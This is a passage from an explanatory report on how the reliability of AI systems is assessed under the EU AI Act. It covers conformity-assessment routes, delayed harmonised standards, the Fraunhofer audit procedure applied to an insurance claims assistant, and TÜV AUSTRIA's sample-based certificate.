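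An assessor who completed only the existing yes-or-no checks would confirm that the provider had run tests and installed alarms, but would not learn whether the system was reliable enough. If an audit criterion were fixed beforehand, performance in real conditions could largely become a yes-or-no check too.

The claims assistant probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, because the list of high-risk uses in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, not claims for damage to homes. If the same vendor sold a tool for pricing health insurance, Article 15 would apply to that tool.

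### Who assesses conformity, and from when

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the supporting standards were late. The table combines the new dates with the assessment rules in the European Commission's *Article 43*. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity.

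| High-risk system | Who assesses conformity | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as pricing health insurance | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices | The provider or a notified body, depending on the product law | 2 August 2028 |

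Many systems already on the market will be exempt from these duties for some time. If a provider lawfully sells its pricing tool before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once the design changes significantly. The provider can also keep selling copies of the unchanged tool. A provider with an unreliable product might therefore have a reason to delay a major repair. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

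When the provider carries out the assessment, it follows a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation, according to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rules. Even careful work of this kind isn't an independent audit, although a buyer of the pricing tool could easily assume that an outside body had tested it.

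A notified body follows the European Commission's *Annex VII*, which combines a process audit with a review of the system's documentation. The body can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body must run adequate tests itself. A provider with convincing test reports may therefore get a certificate without the notified body running the system. The certificate must include the body's conclusions, any conditions on its validity and the information needed to identify the system, but the annex doesn't mention a failure rate.

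The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other uses in Annex III. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### The missing standards for accuracy and robustness

A harmonised standard is a European standard developed at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that providers who follow such a standard benefit from a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference. This means authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

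In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the AI standards. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, was available. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes, it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it.

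The process standard EN 18286 specifies how AI providers should define, implement and maintain a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A provider that follows it can presume that it meets the Act's corresponding quality management requirements, but not that its system is accurate enough for Article 15.

Work on accuracy and robustness began in May 2025 as a single document, prEN 18229-2, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. By July 2026 the Luxembourg data sheet listed Part 2 as a standard on transparency, and its list of major projects included no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN's pages give 4 August 2026 as the starting date for separate projects on accuracy (prEN 18229-4) and robustness (prEN 18229-5).

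This leaves sixteen months before the duties for Annex III systems apply. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the public enquiry on draft EN 18286 would open within weeks, and the standard took legal effect about a year later. At that pace, the drafts on accuracy and robustness would have to reach public enquiry around the end of 2026 to be ready in time.

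CEN and CENELEC have shortened the procedure by letting drafts skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, which they call an exceptional and temporary measure. If a draft skips the vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so providers could already be using a standard while an objection to how it measures robustness remains unresolved. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed. This openness matters because the committees' technical choices can affect which systems pass.

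Even a finished standard on accuracy may not contain a pass mark. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from a European standardisation project, describes Part 4 as containing terminology, requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector. Providers could use such a document to choose and report a metric, but it could hardly set one maximum error rate for both pricing tools and medical scanners.

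If the standards are late and the Commission has not adopted common specifications to replace them, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body to assess their systems. Providers of most other systems in Annex III will still assess their own, without an official method for deciding what "appropriate" accuracy means.

### The Fraunhofer procedure, step by step

The Fraunhofer catalogue offers a method for making that decision. Poretschkin and colleagues start from the harm a system could do, derive criteria from it, and collect evidence that the system meets them. Their reliability chapter could be applied to the claims assistant as follows.

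The vendor begins by rating the most damage that wrong outputs could cause if nobody reviewed them, so it can't justify a lower rating by pointing to the handlers who confirm each proposal. The catalogue gives automated lending decisions as an example of high potential damage and a route planner that wastes energy as an example of medium damage. Refusing a valid €5,000 claim could ruin some households, so "high" seems the safer choice. Under either rating, all five reliability areas are examined.

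Next, the vendor describes the application domain, meaning the inputs the assistant is supposed to process correctly. The operating conditions in the audit criterion already specify these inputs. The description should distinguish them from similar inputs outside the assessment, such as storm-damage claims. The vendor then lists how wrong proposals could cause harm and records how much risk would be acceptable.

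The vendor turns these objectives into metrics with target ranges, and justifies both. For the assistant, the vendor might set targets of at most 1 wrong decision per 100 claims and an average error of at most €20 in the amount. The catalogue recommends using as many metrics as possible, because developers who optimise a system for a single metric can neglect everything else.

The vendor also needs a measure of how well its data covers the domain. The simplest method in the catalogue is to divide the possible inputs into a grid and check that every cell contains data. With three causes of damage, three ranges of cost and two kinds of estimate (typed and handwritten), the grid would have 18 cells. An empty cell for expensive slow leaks with handwritten estimates would show a gap in the data, which the vendor could miss if it looked only at the total number of claims.

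An audit that covers every cell still gives only weak evidence of how reliable the system is in each one, because even a sample of 1,049 claims would include only about 58 per cell.

The vendor then documents the measures it has taken at four levels:

- **Data:** where the training and test claims came from, who checked the answers, and how the vendor prevented the same claims from appearing in both sets
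- **AI component:** a search for weaknesses, and tests on claims that the model did not see in training
- **Embedding:** tests of the complete application under real conditions
- **Operation:** a process for dealing with new kinds of input

The search for weaknesses can reveal that a system gets the right answer for the wrong reason. In the catalogue's example, an image classifier recognised ships mainly by the pattern of waves around them, so its developers retrained it on pictures with more varied waves. The claims assistant might similarly have learned to approve any estimate with a plumber's letterhead, which would work well for genuine estimates but let forged ones through.

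The catalogue illustrates tests under real conditions with an apple-sorting system, which testers should try with every combination of colour, variety and size. If they cannot test every combination, they have to justify their selection. For the claims assistant, these tests would include the policy database and the other surrounding software.

The robustness part of the procedure requires the vendor to list likely disturbances, estimate how often and how strongly each will occur, and define the level of disturbance up to which the assistant should still work correctly. An unreadable photograph is beyond that level, and a separate heading in the catalogue, on intercepting errors, covers whether the assistant detects it.

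At the end, the assessor compares the results with the target ranges and records every deviation. The assessor rates the remaining reliability risks, taken together, as negligible, acceptable but not negligible, or unacceptable. The last step is to consider trade-offs with the other dimensions of trustworthiness.

The procedure requires the vendor to connect its thresholds to possible harm, but it leaves gaps that an insurer should ask about. The criteria for ordinary inputs require a target range but don't prescribe a sample size or confidence level. A vendor could therefore say it meets a limit of 1 failure per 100 claims because it found none in 50, although that sample is too small to show it. The assessor may also judge only whether the vendor's documents are plausible, complete and appropriate. Poretschkin and colleagues note that independent tests give more assurance, so two assessments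 that follow the same catalogue can differ greatly in strength.

### A commercial certificate based on random samples

TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection and certification company, wants statistical testing to be compulsory. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Position Paper EU AI ACT* (2023) calls it the "indispensable and binding core" of a conformity assessment and specifies three elements:

1. a precise definition of the intended use, in a form that allows random selection of cases
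2. minimum performance requirements based on risk
3. statistically valid tests on independent random samples.

The audit criterion for the claims assistant already covers all three.

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) defends the same three elements. It argues, for example, that requiring unbiased training data doesn't help without a statistically testable goal for non-discrimination. The argument applies equally to reliability. Careful work on training data may well reduce the assistant's failures, but the insurer can find out only by measuring them.

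TÜV AUSTRIA has a commercial interest in this position because it sells a certificate, Trusted AI, based on such tests. The position paper links to the product. This interest is a better reason to doubt that tests should be compulsory for every system than to doubt that estimating failure rates requires random samples, because the statistical argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

In addition to the sample test, TÜV AUSTRIA verifies a catalogue of requirements, audits documents and interviews staff, and then inspects the machine learning model and its protection against manipulation. The certificate confirms that the application is robust, safe and suitable for defined uses. The company conducts a monitoring audit every year and requires recertification after three years. This schedule may be too slow for a product whose vendor changes the model every few months.

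The scheme is limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. A classifier that recognises water damage in photographs could qualify, but the complete claims assistant, with its language model and tools, probably couldn't. An agent that can take many different actions makes it harder to define the set of cases to sample from at random, although the insurer can avoid much of this problem by sampling whole claims.

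*AI Assessment in Practice* describes another scheme, under development with a certification company, that covers an AI system from its requirements to its operation. The scheme's developers wrote the paper, so it isn't independent evidence that the scheme works.

The table compares the main approaches. Its last column gives the form of each approach's result, which matters to an insurer that sees only the certificate or final judgement.

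| Approach | What it examines for reliability | Who sets the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's processes | The organisation, for its own products | Certificate for the management system |
| AI Act, notified body | Quality management, and documents on accuracy and robustness; the body's own tests if necessary | The provider, subject to the body's judgement of what is appropriate | Certificate with conclusions and any conditions |
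| Fraunhofer catalogue | Performance on ordinary inputs, robustness, interception of errors, uncertainty estimates and control of changes | The developer, who has to justify it | Judgement on the remaining risks |
| TÜV AUSTRIA | Performance on random samples, robustness and protection against manipulation | Depends on the risk of the application | Certificate of suitability for defined uses |

None of these results is a failure rate. If someone has measured one, the insurer has to look for it in the test report that the certificate is based on.

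### The auditor's skills, access and independence

The reliability of a certificate depends partly on whether the auditor understands the system. The Digital Omnibus introduces codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body may assess. Systems that process images, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents have separate codes, which authorities combine with codes for the product or biometric use. A body competent to assess a medical image classifier therefore doesn't automatically qualify to assess an agent in a medical device. The codes don't set a minimum number of test cases or an acceptable error rate.

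There may also be too few qualified bodies at first. Under certain conditions, the European Union lets bodies already notified under its product laws assess high-risk AI in products covered by those laws for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products apply. To continue after that, the bodies will need a designation under the AI Act, which they can apply for at any time.

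Under Annex VII, a notified body can have full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means of verifying conformity. An auditor can still measure failures without seeing the parameters, by counting wrong outputs. The restriction would be a greater obstacle to finding out why the system fails, or to looking for a weakness that ordinary test cases don't reveal.

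Independence is harder to secure because the provider chooses the notified body. A provider that could apply to several bodies at once might wait for the most lenient one. Annex VII guards against this by requiring the provider to declare in writing that it hasn't filed the same application with another body. Notified bodies still have a commercial interest in attracting future customers.

Public authorities have a larger role for some systems. The Commission's AI Office will supervise many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and the Commission will be responsible for assessing those that require third-party assessment before sale. The AI Office can order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent experts and auditors. These powers could give an auditor more leverage than a contract with the provider does, but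 they are meant for enforcing the Act, not for measuring reliability for individual buyers.

### Few published results

Few published audit reports give a failure rate for a named AI system. Verma, Padh and Thelisson noted that companies rarely share the results of internal audits. Under Annex VII, the notified body gives the report of each periodic audit to the provider. An outsider may therefore know that a system has a certificate but be unable to check the sample, the threshold or the number of failures.

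The accuracy declaration that Article 15 requires will give buyers some figures, but its usefulness will depend on the detail. "95 per cent accurate" would not help a buyer much with a decision. The declaration would be more useful if the provider reported that the system decided 1,900 of 2,000 randomly chosen cases correctly, and specified when it drew the cases, which version it tested and what it counted as wrong. For products outside the high-risk rules, such as the claims assistant, the insurer can require the same details in the purchase contract and ask for the full test report along with any certificate.
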